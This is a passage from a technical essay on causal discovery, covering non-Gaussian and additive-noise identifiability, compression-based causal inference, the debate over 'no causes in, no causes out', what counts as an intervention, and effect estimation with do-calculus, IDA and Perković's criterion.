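R is uncorrelated with Y, as least-squares residuals always are, but it is not independent of Y. If Y is 2, X and N₂ must both be 1, so R is 0. If Y is 0, then N₂ = −X, and R can be anything from −1 to 1. In general, |R| can be at most 1 − |Y|/2. A reverse model with independent noise would need R to have the same spread at every value of Y. Any other slope would leave the residual correlated with Y. Among linear models with independent noise and no hidden common cause, only X → Y fits.

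A scatter plot shows why Gaussian noise removes this asymmetry. If we plot N₂ against X, uniform noise fills a square. Y and R measure position along the square's diagonals, and how far a point can lie along one diagonal depends on where it is along the other. Gaussian noise with equal variances forms a round cloud, which looks the same however we rotate it. Y and R are then independent, just as X and N₂ are, and the reverse model fits perfectly.

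*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) derives the general result from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable in both sums must be Gaussian. Y and R both contain X and N₂, so a linear model can be reversed only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

In 2006, Shimizu and colleagues extended this to any number of variables with the *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model*, or LiNGAM. If all the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, the observational distribution determines the whole graph. The theorem requires every arrow to have a nonzero coefficient, but it does not require faithfulness. One algorithm regresses the other variables on each candidate in turn and finds one that is independent of the residuals. It puts that variable first in the causal order,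 removes its contribution from the others and repeats.

Ni warns that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about causal direction in a finite sample, and that hidden common causes and measurement errors can invalidate the argument. LiNGAM also does not apply to yes/no variables because, although non-Gaussian, they are not sums of independent noise terms.

### Curved effects

An *additive-noise model* allows the effect to be curved but still requires the noise to be added on:

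Y := f(X) + N, with N independent of X

Suppose people who exercise moderately sleep best, and the noise is small. People who sleep badly exercise either much more or much less than average, while the best sleepers exercise about the average amount. In a model where sleep causes exercise, the noise would have to form two groups for bad sleepers and one for good sleepers, so it could not be independent of sleep.

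Peters, Mooij and colleagues show in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) that such reversals are rarely possible. If X and N are both Gaussian, a reverse additive-noise model exists only when f is a straight line. For other distributions, the density of X must satisfy a particular differential equation. Under mild conditions, the densities that satisfy it for a given f and noise distribution lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of all continuous distributions is infinite-dimensional. Zhang and Hyvärinen sorted the exceptions into five classes. f is linear in two of them, including the Gaussian case, and in the other three it always rises or always falls and flattens out at one end. The direction is therefore identifiable whenever f rises and then falls.

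Peters and colleagues also prove a version of the result for many variables. Their algorithm works backwards from the last variable in the causal order. It regresses each variable on all the others, looks for one whose residual is independent of them, removes that variable and repeats.

These results depend on excluding models in which the noise is not additive. If Y could be any function of X and N, a reverse model would always fit. Someone who finds additive noise in one direction must therefore judge it unlikely that a more complicated mechanism in the other direction produced that pattern by coincidence. The regression must also be good, because a badly fitted curve can leave residuals that depend on the cause even in the correct direction, as Ni points out.

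### Equal variances depend on the units

Linear Gaussian models also become identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance, as Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*. In the earlier model, X has variance 1 and Y := X + N, where N also has variance 1. The reverse model fits the same data, but its noise terms have variance 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, so the assumption rules it out. A variable with no causes varies only with its own noise, while every other variable also varies with its causes. The variable with the smallest variance can therefore come first in the causal order.

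The answer can change with the units of measurement. If we measure sleep in units twice as large, every value of Y is halved and the variance of Y falls to 0.5. The reverse model is now X := Y + M, where M has variance 0.5. This model fits the data exactly and has equal noise variances, so the same assumption now implies the opposite arrow. Peters and colleagues conclude that it is not sensible to use this result in many applications.

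Counts have natural units, which avoids the problem. Suppose each count follows a Poisson distribution whose rate depends on its causes. A count with no causes then has a variance equal to its mean, while a count with causes has a variance above its mean because its causes vary. But the variance can also exceed the mean if there is a hidden common cause or the Poisson assumption is wrong.

### Reading the order from the variances

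*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that the usual ways of simulating additive-noise models can accidentally reveal the causal order, because variance tends to increase along it. Some algorithms that search for graphs by continuous optimisation had performed remarkably well on such data. Reisach and colleagues found that a simple baseline could match them. When they standardised the data, giving every variable the same variance, the algorithms failed to find even the correct equivalence class.

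This can happen with least squares. Ni describes an early algorithm of this kind, NOTEARS, which minimises the total squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. In the example with equal noise variances, the total error is 1 + 1 = 2 for the correct direction and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the reverse. Halving Y changes these totals to 1.25 and 1, so least squares selects the wrong direction.

Reisach and colleagues found that the usual ways of generating data also leave a pattern in the covariances, so standardising does not make simulations a fair test. Good results on simulated data may therefore be weak evidence of how a method performs on real data.

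### Accuracy on real pairs

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij and Peters, 2014) describes a benchmark of 100 real cause–effect pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. Mooij and Peters found that some methods could distinguish cause from effect, but that statistically significant conclusions would require more data.

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, tested 21 methods and variants on this benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 73.3%, and 11 of the 21 scored below 62%, including the additive-noise method at 60.4%. Random guessing on 100 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the range is wider here because many pairs come from the same data set. The best methods probably do better than guessing, but they still get more than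 a quarter of the pairs wrong.

Some of what they detect may be an artifact of measurement, because the causes in this benchmark tend to take fewer distinct values than the effects. Brogueira and Figueiredo tested their method on pairs without this difference, and its performance did not drop much.

### Ordinary scores give a tie

Several of the methods they tested, including the most accurate, SLOPE, choose the direction that gives the shortest description of the data. The Bayesian information criterion can be read as a description length too:

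score = log-likelihood − (d/2) log n

The number of parameters is d, and the number of observations is n. With the sign reversed and logarithms in base 2, the score is a number of bits. For a sample of 1,000 people that matches the original exercise table, encoding the data takes about 1,722 bits and encoding the three probabilities takes another 15. The total is the same for both directions of the arrow, as it is for any two equivalent graphs in the unrestricted discrete and linear Gaussian families.

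To break the tie, a description has to exploit some regularity in the numbers themselves.

### Describing cause and mechanism separately

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) base such a method on *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s on a chosen universal computer. K(t | s) is the length of the shortest program that prints t when given s as input.

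Their *algorithmic Markov condition* applies to individual objects, such as texts or genomes, which strings x₁, …, xₙ describe. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the objects that it does not influence provide no further help in compressing it. Equivalently, up to a constant,

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | parents of x₁) + … + K(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

where each set of parents is given in its shortest description. If two people write down the same 1,000 random-looking digits, the condition implies that one copied the other or that both used a common source. But if the digits turn out to be the binary expansion of π, a short program generates them, so the match needs no causal explanation.

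This condition alone can identify only the equivalence class because, as *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out, describing x first and then y takes as many bits as the reverse, up to a constant.

Janzing and Schölkopf add a second postulate, the *independence of mechanisms*. If X causes Y, then the distribution of X should contain no information about the mechanism that turns X into Y. The shortest description of the joint distribution should therefore describe the two separately at no extra cost:

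K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)), up to a constant

In their main example, X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. X could record whether people exercise and Y how long they sleep. In the forward direction, P(X) needs no parameters and P(Y | X) needs μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, P(Y) has two humps and already needs all three numbers. P(X | Y) is an S-shaped curve:

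P(X=1 | y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²))

This S-curve depends on μ and λ/σ², which P(Y) has already determined, so describing the curve separately from P(Y) would repeat information. By the usual rule, each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a million observations, so the parameters take about 30 bits in the forward direction and 50 in the reverse. If sleep caused exercise, it would be a strange coincidence for the curve's position and slope to match the humps exactly.

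The original exercise table gives no such clue, because both directions use the same probabilities.

The postulate can also fail. In a time series whose rules never change, the same mechanism operates at every step, so the mechanisms are as dependent as possible. Janzing and Schölkopf show that the forward rule can then determine the backward rule, which is therefore no more complex. They also cite a proof that the postulate implies faithfulness, so the heating controller, which breaks faithfulness, must break the postulate too. It does so because its setting can be calculated from the properties of the house.

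### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a string's shortest description, is uncomputable, because a program that could compute it for every string would solve the halting problem. Practical methods have to measure description length with particular codes instead, and these can miss regularities.

Complexity also depends on the language in which the programs are written. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) states the *invariance theorem*: for any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that

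|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c for every string s

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It hardly matters for very long strings, but *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls it a fundamental problem for short ones, because any given string is as simple as possible on some computer.

A different language can therefore reverse the arrow in the two-humped example. If the language has one-letter names for that two-humped curve and the matching S-curve, the reverse description takes only a few bits, while the forward description must either state the three numbers or calculate them from the built-in curves. More data helps only slowly, since the forward direction's original 20-bit advantage grows to just 30 bits with a billion observations.

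Practical codes can also give opposite answers. SLOPE and LCUBE both fit curves by least squares and count the bits needed to describe the curve and the residuals, but they use different families of curves. On five sets of simulated pairs, Brogueira and Figueiredo found that LCUBE was right every time and SLOPE on only 7% to 28% of pairs, so the two methods usually chose opposite causal directions. On the real pairs, SLOPE scored 73.3% and LCUBE 58.9%. Brogueira and Figueiredo also argue that existing methods of this kind barely measure the complexity of the cause. In practice, these methods mostly compare how well a curve fits in each direction.

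One might reply that a language with a special name for the two-humped curve already contains the answer, and that only natural languages should count. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the choice of computer as an open problem, but suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural way of encoding programs than for a natural computer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) reports experiments in which some simple models of computation seemed to converge somewhat in their rankings of short strings.

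Suppose the permitted languages can all translate one another within c bits. The description of each causal direction has two terms, and changing languages changes each term by at most c bits, so the difference in length between the two descriptions changes by at most 4c bits. If one direction's description is shorter by more than 4c bits in one permitted language, it is therefore shorter in all of them.

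This helps little in the two-humped example, where the gap is 20 bits and a translator could easily be longer. But the gap can be much larger when the variables are complex. Janzing and Schölkopf give an example in which X and Y are strings of n bits. One random pattern of n bits determines the distribution of X, and another determines the mechanism. The forward description takes 2n bits, but both parts of the reverse description depend on both patterns, so it takes 4n. With n = 10,000, the gap is 20,000 bits, so the forward description remains shorter with any translator under 5,000 bits. The sample size needed to learn the patterns grows only with the logarithm of n.

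Choosing a description language is still an assumption about the world. In *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) say the researcher's judgement lies in choosing a class of computers, rather than a family of distributions as in the usual approach. They define a weaker notion of causality, as whatever direction the shortest model uses, and do not claim that compression recovers a true graph.

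### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) infers temporal order from independences without starting from a graph on a fixed list of variables. A *finite factored set* represents every possible outcome as a combination of separate factors, much as coordinates represent a point. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two variables have non-overlapping histories exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

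Suppose 30% of people exercise, and sleep matches exercise (good with it, bad without it) with probability 0.8 in both groups. Let Z record whether the two match. Z is independent of exercise but not of sleep, because the two match for 63% of good sleepers and 90% of bad ones. If this independence is not a coincidence, the histories of exercise and Z do not overlap. Sleep and Z together determine exercise, so every factor in the history of exercise must be in the history of sleep or the history of Z. None of them is in the history of Z, so they are all in the history of sleep. By the same argument, the history of sleep also contains the history of Z, so exercise comes before sleep.

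A learner that tests only exercise and sleep would find them dependent and leave the arrow undirected. Garrabrant's method can infer an order because it also considers variables computed from the data, such as Z. In this example it resembles an additive-noise model, with Z as the noise. It also needs an assumption similar to faithfulness. In the original table, where half of people exercise, Z is independent of exercise and also of sleep. No factored set can explain both independences, so the method gives no order.

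Coming before another variable is also weaker than causing it. Suppose a hidden variable, such as having a job with regular hours, completely determines whether people exercise and also influences their sleep. Exercise then has the same history as the job and comes before sleep, but making everyone exercise would not change how anyone sleeps.

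## No causes in, no causes out

Faithfulness, additive noise and the independence of mechanisms can help a learner find causal directions in observational data, but each is an assumption about how the data arose. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright used the slogan "no causes in, no causes out" for her argument that causal conclusions always require causal input.

In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, first published in 1989, Cartwright (1994) treats probabilities as an instrument for measuring what causes can do, and asks which assumptions make the instrument reliable. Cartwright was not arguing that causes are unknowable. A thermometer also depends on the assumption that its liquid expands with heat, which a single reading cannot confirm.

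Suppose that a cause raises the probability of its effect when we hold the effect's other causes fixed. To apply this test to exercise and sleep, we should hold regular working hours fixed if they influence both, but not a doctor's visit that is only a collider. We need to know some causal relations already to make that choice.

Pearl (2018), in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, uses the slogan to answer a question from a reader, Igor Mandel. Mandel described a researcher who measures the carbohydrates, water and fibre in many foods but has never heard of fat or protein. In his example, water and fibre supply no calories but correlate with them, so a regression gives both nonzero coefficients. Mandel asked whether any method could discover from the data that their true effects are zero. Pearl replied that none could without further assumptions.

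### Four premises

The argument behind the slogan has four steps:

1. The observational distribution does not determine causal claims.
2. Anyone who draws a causal conclusion from it must therefore add an assumption.
3. That assumption has causal content.
4. Observation alone cannot confirm it.

To prove the first step, Pearl imagines a criterion by which P(X, Y) implies that X causes Y. He then draws a graph with the arrow Y → X, adds hidden variables and joins every pair of variables. With suitable parameters, this graph can produce any distribution, including P(X, Y). The criterion would therefore give the same answer even if Y caused X. The hierarchy theorem is a similar result about almost every causal model.

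The second step follows, although the added assumption need not be certain. A Bayesian can use prior probabilities instead, but if two models always have equal likelihoods, any preference between them comes from the prior.

The third step is true almost by definition. Pearl calls an assumption statistical if we can express it in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if we cannot. Rival models that fit the data share that distribution, so no statistical assumption can separate them. Defined this way, "causal" covers very different assumptions. For example, the fact that people exercised before they went to bed counts as causal because it is not in the exercise table, even though it does not mention causes. It helps only when combined with the principle that effects never precede their causes. Similarly, a preference for short descriptions identifies a cause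 only if we also assume that the shorter description follows the causal direction.

The fourth step is worded carefully because observation can refute some causal assumptions. For example, if unmeasured stress influences both sleep and diet, the independences among exercise, sleep, diet and food prices can rule out every DAG on those four variables. An analyst would then have to give up either faithfulness or the assumption that no common cause is hidden. But observations consistent with these assumptions don't confirm them, because models that violate them can fit the same observations.

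Pearl had also told Mandel that graphs show which implications of a model the data can test, and which of its conclusions would still be correct if another specified model were true. Mandel objected that this leaves a vicious circle, in which a researcher with a wrong model sees data that seem to support it. Pearl's tools help a researcher who can specify the alternative model, but not one who doesn't know about a variable in it, such as fat.

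### Particular causes from general assumptions

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed a theory of causal inference that seems to contradict the slogan. Its assumptions are general, such as the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, but it can be used to identify particular causes. In the Y structure, for example, we can infer that sleep influences concentration without assuming it.

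Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, describes a case from James Robins that needs only three variables and their order in time. Suppose people exercise, then sleep, then try to concentrate the next day, and exercise is independent of concentration given sleep. The Y structure needs a fourth variable to establish that sleep does not influence exercise, but here the order in time establishes it. Faithfulness then rules out a hidden common cause of sleep and concentration, by the same argument as in the Y structure, so sleep must be a cause of concentration.

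Pearl's textbook *Causality* defines *inferred causation* in a similar way. C has a causal influence on E if every *minimal* structure that fits the data, including structures with hidden variables, contains a chain of arrows from C to E. A structure is minimal if no other structure that fits is strictly more restrictive, that is, able to produce only some of the same distributions. If exercise and a quiet bedroom are independent causes of sleep, minimality favours the collider over any complete graph, because the collider can produce only distributions in which the two causes are independent. Minimality is a version of Occam's razor, and like faithfulness it can favour the wrong graph when effects cancel.

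These results refute a strong version of the slogan, that we must already know some particular causes to discover others. That version would also make it hard to explain how anyone discovered a cause in the first place. The results don't refute a weaker version, that causal conclusions require causal assumptions. Pearl accepts the weaker version and calls faithfulness a mild assumption, "but still causal". Scheines also accepts it, denies any attempt to "pull causal rabbits out of a statistical hat", and describes the theory as a study of what follows from different assumptions.

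The remaining dispute is whether the general assumptions are reasonable. Cartwright's *Causation* lists cases where the Markov condition or faithfulness fails. One involves causes that act by chance and produce a by-product. Suppose a chemical process succeeds 80% of the time, and whenever it succeeds it makes both a useful product and a pollutant. The process is the only cause of each. The Markov condition therefore requires the product and the pollutant to be independent once we know the process has run, but seeing the product raises the probability of the pollutant from 80% to 100%.

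A defender could add a variable for whether the reaction succeeded, and the condition would hold again. This reply works only if such an intermediate event exists, which is less obvious when the chance is irreducible. Scheines agrees that the condition can be unreasonable in quantum mechanics.

Another general assumption is that the causal model has no loops. Being overweight can discourage exercise, and lack of exercise can make people overweight. We can avoid a loop by using a separate variable for each day's weight and exercise, but surveys usually record only one value of each, which summarises months.

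### How likely is it that nothing is hidden?

In the three-variable case, we can rule out a hidden cause of sleep and concentration only because it would require a coincidence. Suppose all variables have variance 1 and all effects are linear. Exercise raises sleep by 0.5 and concentration by 0.24, an unmeasured calm temperament raises both sleep and concentration by 0.6, and sleep has no effect on concentration. The correlation is then 0.5 between exercise and sleep, 0.48 between sleep and concentration, and 0.24 between exercise and concentration, which is exactly the product of the first two. With Gaussian noise, this makes exercise and concentration independent given sleep. A learner that assumes faithfulness would wrongly conclude that sleep raises concentration by 0.48.

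According to Scheines, Robins believes that unmeasured confounders always affect epidemiological data, and so would rather give up faithfulness than accept that sleep and concentration have no hidden common cause. Robins and Wasserman formalized this belief in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, proving that causal relationships are not identifiable from the data alone, even under faithfulness, if the probability that there are no unmeasured common causes is small relative to the sample size.

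A rough calculation shows what "small" means here. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that sleep and concentration have no hidden common cause. Suppose also that the partial correlation between exercise and concentration given sleep is exactly zero if there is no such cause, and equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 if there is one. Even if the sample correlation is zero, the best possible result for the hypothesis of no hidden common cause, data from 1,000 people multiply the odds by about 25, and data from a million people by about 800. The factor grows only with the square root of the sample size, so it takes about 157 million people to reach even odds.

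Robins and Wasserman argue that such low odds reflect what professionals in epidemiology, econometrics and social science believe. There are so many potential confounders that it would be surprising if none influenced both variables. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or exclude small effects, and that even a fairly large association does not justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

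Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson defended the possibility of inference without background knowledge in a reply. Recruiting more people does not make hidden causes more common, so it seems odd that the theorem lets the probability of having none shrink as the sample grows. If that probability were fixed at any value above zero, enough data would overcome the researcher's doubts in the calculation above. But 157 million people is far more than most studies can recruit, so the theorem may still describe real studies better than the usual limit does. The right odds also depend on the field, since an engineer testing a shielded circuit has better reason than an epidemiologist to think that nothing is hidden.

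Other critics rejected the whole approach. Humphreys and Freedman (1999) called claims to have a rigorous engine for inferring causation from association "premature at best".

### Writing down the probability of everything

An analyst can add causal assumptions without noticing, because the same diagram can summarize independences or represent causal relationships. Dawid (2010), in *Beware of the DAG!*, warns that drawing causal conclusions from independences needs more explicit justification than it usually gets, and recommends keeping formal causal language separate from intuitive causal assumptions. Dawid has also proposed a framework for causal inference based on statistical decision theory. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes this framework as compatible with causal graphs in many respects.

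Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that ordinary probability is enough for causal inference, with no special language, provided the analyst writes down a joint distribution that covers the system both as observed and under intervention.

In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin. The model has variables for headache severity Z, dose T and duration Y in the observed setting, and a second set, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for a setting in which someone else assigns the dose. Three assumptions describe the second setting:

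- Z\* has the same distribution as Z.
- T\* equals the assigned dose, whatever the severity.
- Y\* depends on Z\* and T\* in the same way that Y depends on Z and T.

The two settings also share their unknown parameters, so the survey data give information about both. The expected duration under an assigned dose t is then proportional to t^(−c), where c measures how well aspirin works. In one simulation by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, c is 1, so assigning twice the dose halves the expected duration. In that simulation's observed setting, however, people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about 55% longer on average, because their headaches were worse to begin with.

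The calculation uses only ordinary probability, and its answer matches the adjustment formula. But nobody can verify from the survey that duration would depend on severity and dose in the same way if someone else assigned the dose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that causal questions require significant assumptions, and regard most of their disagreement with Pearl as a dispute over the word "statistical". The assumption linking the two settings is causal by Pearl's definition, because it concerns variables that nobody has observed. The argument by Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore shows that probability theory can express causal assumptions, but the assumptions are still needed.

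### When an action counts as an intervention

Even experiments may not escape the slogan. They can show which of two rival models makes correct predictions, but only after someone decides which real actions correspond to do(X=x) in the model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a natural way of deciding this makes the test uninformative.

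They illustrate the problem with an imaginary dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated variables, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A moves to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When Omar finds an action that sets B to 5 and leaves A alone, Sofia says her prediction was correct. But she would have rejected any action that changed A as a test, so her prediction could not have failed even if B caused A.

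An action might count as an intervention on certain variables if it gives them the intended distribution, leaves every other variable depending on its parents as the model describes, and creates no new dependences. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these three conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. Under this definition, every causal model that fits the observations would pass every experiment.

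They also prove that no rule for matching actions to interventions can avoid this circularity while meeting four reasonable requirements:

- If an action produces the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the analyst is considering.
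- An action that creates dependences the graph does not allow counts as no intervention.

A rule that allows real tests must give up at least one of these. For example, we could count any action that sets B to 5 as an intervention on B, whatever happens to A, as long as it creates no new dependences. Omar's first attempt to set B to 5 would then refute Sofia's model, but a clumsy action could also refute a correct model. Another rule counts only the simplest available action that sets B to 5, which requires a way to measure simplicity.

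### What randomised experiments assume

The same problem arises if a lottery decides who is told to exercise, and 80% of those people sleep well, compared with 20% of the others. Someone who believes that sleep causes exercise could reply that the lottery must have changed people's sleep directly. To reject this reply, we need the causal assumption that the lottery affected sleep only through exercise.

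This assumption is still much weaker than those observational studies need. Cox (2004) credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with showing, in the 1920s and 1930s, that randomisation itself can justify conclusions about treatment effects and their uncertainty. The researcher does not have to list the other causes of sleep, because a fair lottery is independent of all of them before treatment begins.

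Scheines gives an example of an experiment that fails because it affects more than its target. Researchers want to know whether athletic performance affects confidence, so they give people a drug that weakens their muscles. The drug also increases anxiety, which lowers confidence directly. By assigning the drug at random, the researchers could learn its effect on confidence, but not the effect of performance on confidence.

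Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines claim that the theory of randomised experiments rests on an instance of the causal Markov condition. Cartwright disagrees, because an ideal experiment gives correct results even when the condition fails. If engineers decide by lottery when to run the chemical process, they will find the product after 80% of the runs and never otherwise. This is the correct effect, even though the product and the pollutant still violate the condition. The experiment therefore does not need the whole condition, but it does need the lottery to be independent of the other causes of the outcome. The usual reason for believing this is that the lottery has no causal connection with them, and inferring independence from the absence of causal connection is a special case of the Markov condition.

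For some systems, no experiment can change one mechanism at a time. Cartwright's example is a carburettor, which mixes air and fuel for a car engine. Several of its causal laws depend on the shape of the same chamber. An engineer might widen the air passage to let more fuel through, but this would also change the drop in air pressure that sucks fuel out of the nozzle, so less fuel might get through instead. An experiment could measure the overall effect of the new shape, but not the effect of changing one of these laws alone, because no change of shape does that.

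## Effects that all the rival graphs agree on

A researcher can work out an effect without knowing which causal graph is true if every graph that fits the data and the assumptions gives that effect the same value. The methods for checking this build on methods for a single known graph, where the remaining difficulty is unmeasured variables.

### Calculating with a known graph

Pearl's *do-calculus*, published in 1995, has three rules for rewriting a probability that involves an intervention. The aim is to reach an expression that contains only observational probabilities. To apply a rule to a variable Z, first delete the arrows into any other variable that an intervention sets. Then check whether Z is separated from the outcome, given the other variables in the expression:

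1. *Ignoring an observation.* If Z is separated from the outcome, drop the observation of Z.
2. *Swapping an action for an observation.* Delete the arrows out of Z as well. If Z is now separated from the outcome, setting Z to a value and observing that value give the same answer.
3. *Ignoring an action.* Delete the arrows into Z instead. If Z is now separated from the outcome, drop the intervention on Z. (The arrows into Z stay if the expression conditions on a descendant of Z.)

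Take the earlier graph in which exercise affects sleep only by making people tired in the evening, and exercise and sleep share a hidden cause:

exercise → tiredness → sleep, with exercise ↔ sleep

The do-calculus derives the front-door formula for this graph in three steps:

- Exercise and tiredness have no common cause, so rule 2 replaces P(tiredness | do(exercise)) with P(tiredness | exercise).
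- Once an intervention decides who exercises, tiredness and sleep have no common cause either. Rule 2 therefore lets us treat the observed tiredness as if we had set it. Rule 3 then drops the intervention on exercise, which affects sleep only through tiredness.
- What remains is the effect of tiredness on sleep. Rules 2 and 3 show that adjusting for exercise gives this effect.

With the figures used earlier, the formula shows that exercise raises the share of good sleepers by 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%, compared with a raw difference of 44 points.

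Huang and Valtorta (2012) proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that if the graph makes an effect identifiable, some sequence of the three rules will produce a formula for it. If exercise also affected sleep directly, for example by making muscles sore, no sequence would work, and no other method could determine the effect from these data and this graph alone.

### Trying every possible set of parents

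When the graph is unknown but there are no hidden common causes, a researcher can calculate the effect separately for each graph in the equivalence class. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) introduced a method for this called IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"). It assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian and the data are faithful. IDA first estimates the essential graph and lists the possible sets of parents of the treatment. For each set, it regresses the outcome on the treatment and those parents, and records the treatment's coefficient. If the outcome is one of the parents, the effect is zero.

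Take the essential graph X — Y — Z, with every variable scaled to variance 1. The correlation is 0.8 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z, so it is 0.4 between X and Z.

| Graph | Parents of X | Effect of X on Z | Parents of Y | Effect of Y on Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | none | 0.4 | X | 0.5 |
| X ← Y → Z | Y | 0 | none | 0.5 |
| X ← Y ← Z | Y | 0 | Z | 0 |

The effect of X on Z is therefore either 0.4 or 0, and the effect of Y on Z is either 0.5 or 0. Neither effect is identifiable, but the analysis rules out all other values, including negative ones. In other systems, all the possible values may be positive, and then the effect must be positive. The smallest absolute value among them is a lower bound on the size of the effect, and IDA uses this bound to rank possible causes.

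Listing every graph becomes impractical beyond about ten variables. Maathuis and colleagues proved that you can find all the distinct effects by looking only at the plain lines attached to the treatment. Any choice of directions for these lines that creates no new v-structure at the treatment occurs in some member of the class. In the earlier example of 50 separate pairs, each variable has only two possible sets of parents, although the class contains 2⁵⁰ graphs. The shortcut doesn't show how many graphs give each effect.

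### Testing IDA on yeast

*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) tested IDA on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes. IDA used only measurements from 63 cultures of ordinary yeast. To check its predictions, the researchers measured how gene activity changed in 234 other strains, each with one gene deleted. They counted a prediction as correct if the effect was among the largest 10% of those measured. Of IDA's 50 strongest predictions, 33 were correct, compared with 10 for the lasso and 8 for the elastic net, two standard regression methods. Random guessing would get about 5 right.

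Regression can rank causes badly because it holds the other variables fixed. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, each unit of X₂ directly raises the outcome by 2, but it also raises two other variables by 0.8 each, and each of these lowers the outcome by 1 per unit. In absolute value, X₂ has the largest regression coefficient of the three variables, 2, but the smallest total effect, 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4.

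IDA did much worse in a later test. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) used a larger data set, with 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 deletion strains. A prediction counted as correct if deleting one gene pushed the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. About 9.2% of pairs met this standard, so a random guess was about as likely to be correct as in the first test. Only two of IDA's top eight predictions were correct, which is within the range expected from guessing. A method that also used data from other deletions got six right.

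Peter Bühlmann, one of IDA's inventors, co-wrote *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016), which reports that the original yeast result depends rather sensitively on the definition of a correct prediction. According to *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021), scores on the larger data set make causal methods look more accurate than they are, because correct predictions are more likely than incorrect ones to have an experimental result to check them against. The yeast tests therefore give some reason to use IDA for choosing which experiments to run first, but little reason to trust its individual predictions.

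### When one formula fits the whole class

*Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2019) gives a way to check whether an effect is identifiable without listing the possible parents. It applies to essential graphs, with or without extra arrows from background knowledge, provided there are no hidden common causes. A path from the treatment to the outcome is *possibly causal* if no arrow in the graph points from a later variable on the path to an earlier one. The effect is identifiable if and only if no possibly causal path starts with a plain line.

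For example, suppose the essential graph is

country home — quiet bedroom → sleep ← exercise

The effect of a quiet bedroom on sleep meets the condition. The plain line at "quiet bedroom" leads only to "country home", not on to sleep, so the effect is P(sleep | quiet bedroom) whichever way the line points. The effect of a country home on sleep fails the condition because the only path from "country home" to sleep starts with the plain line. If living in the country makes bedrooms quieter, it affects sleep, but if people with quiet bedrooms tend to move to the country, it does not. Someone who knew the line's direction could replace it with an arrow, which would make the effect identifiable.

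Perković also gives a formula for every identifiable effect. The formula treats variables connected by plain lines as a single block, because their joint distribution is the same whichever way the lines point. It multiplies the probabilities of the blocks given their parents, leaving out the treatment's factor, and then sums over the variables that are not of interest. For one treatment and one outcome, if the effect is not zero, this gives the same answer as adjusting for the treatment's known parents.

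With two treatments, adjustment can fail even when the formula works. Suppose a first dose of a drug changes blood pressure, blood pressure influences the size of the second dose, and all three affect recovery. Adjusting for blood pressure removes part of the first dose's effect, but leaving it out confounds the effect of the second. The formula instead averages over the blood pressure that the first dose would produce:

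P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σᵥ P(y | x₁, x₂, v) P(v | x₁)

### Allowing for hidden common causes

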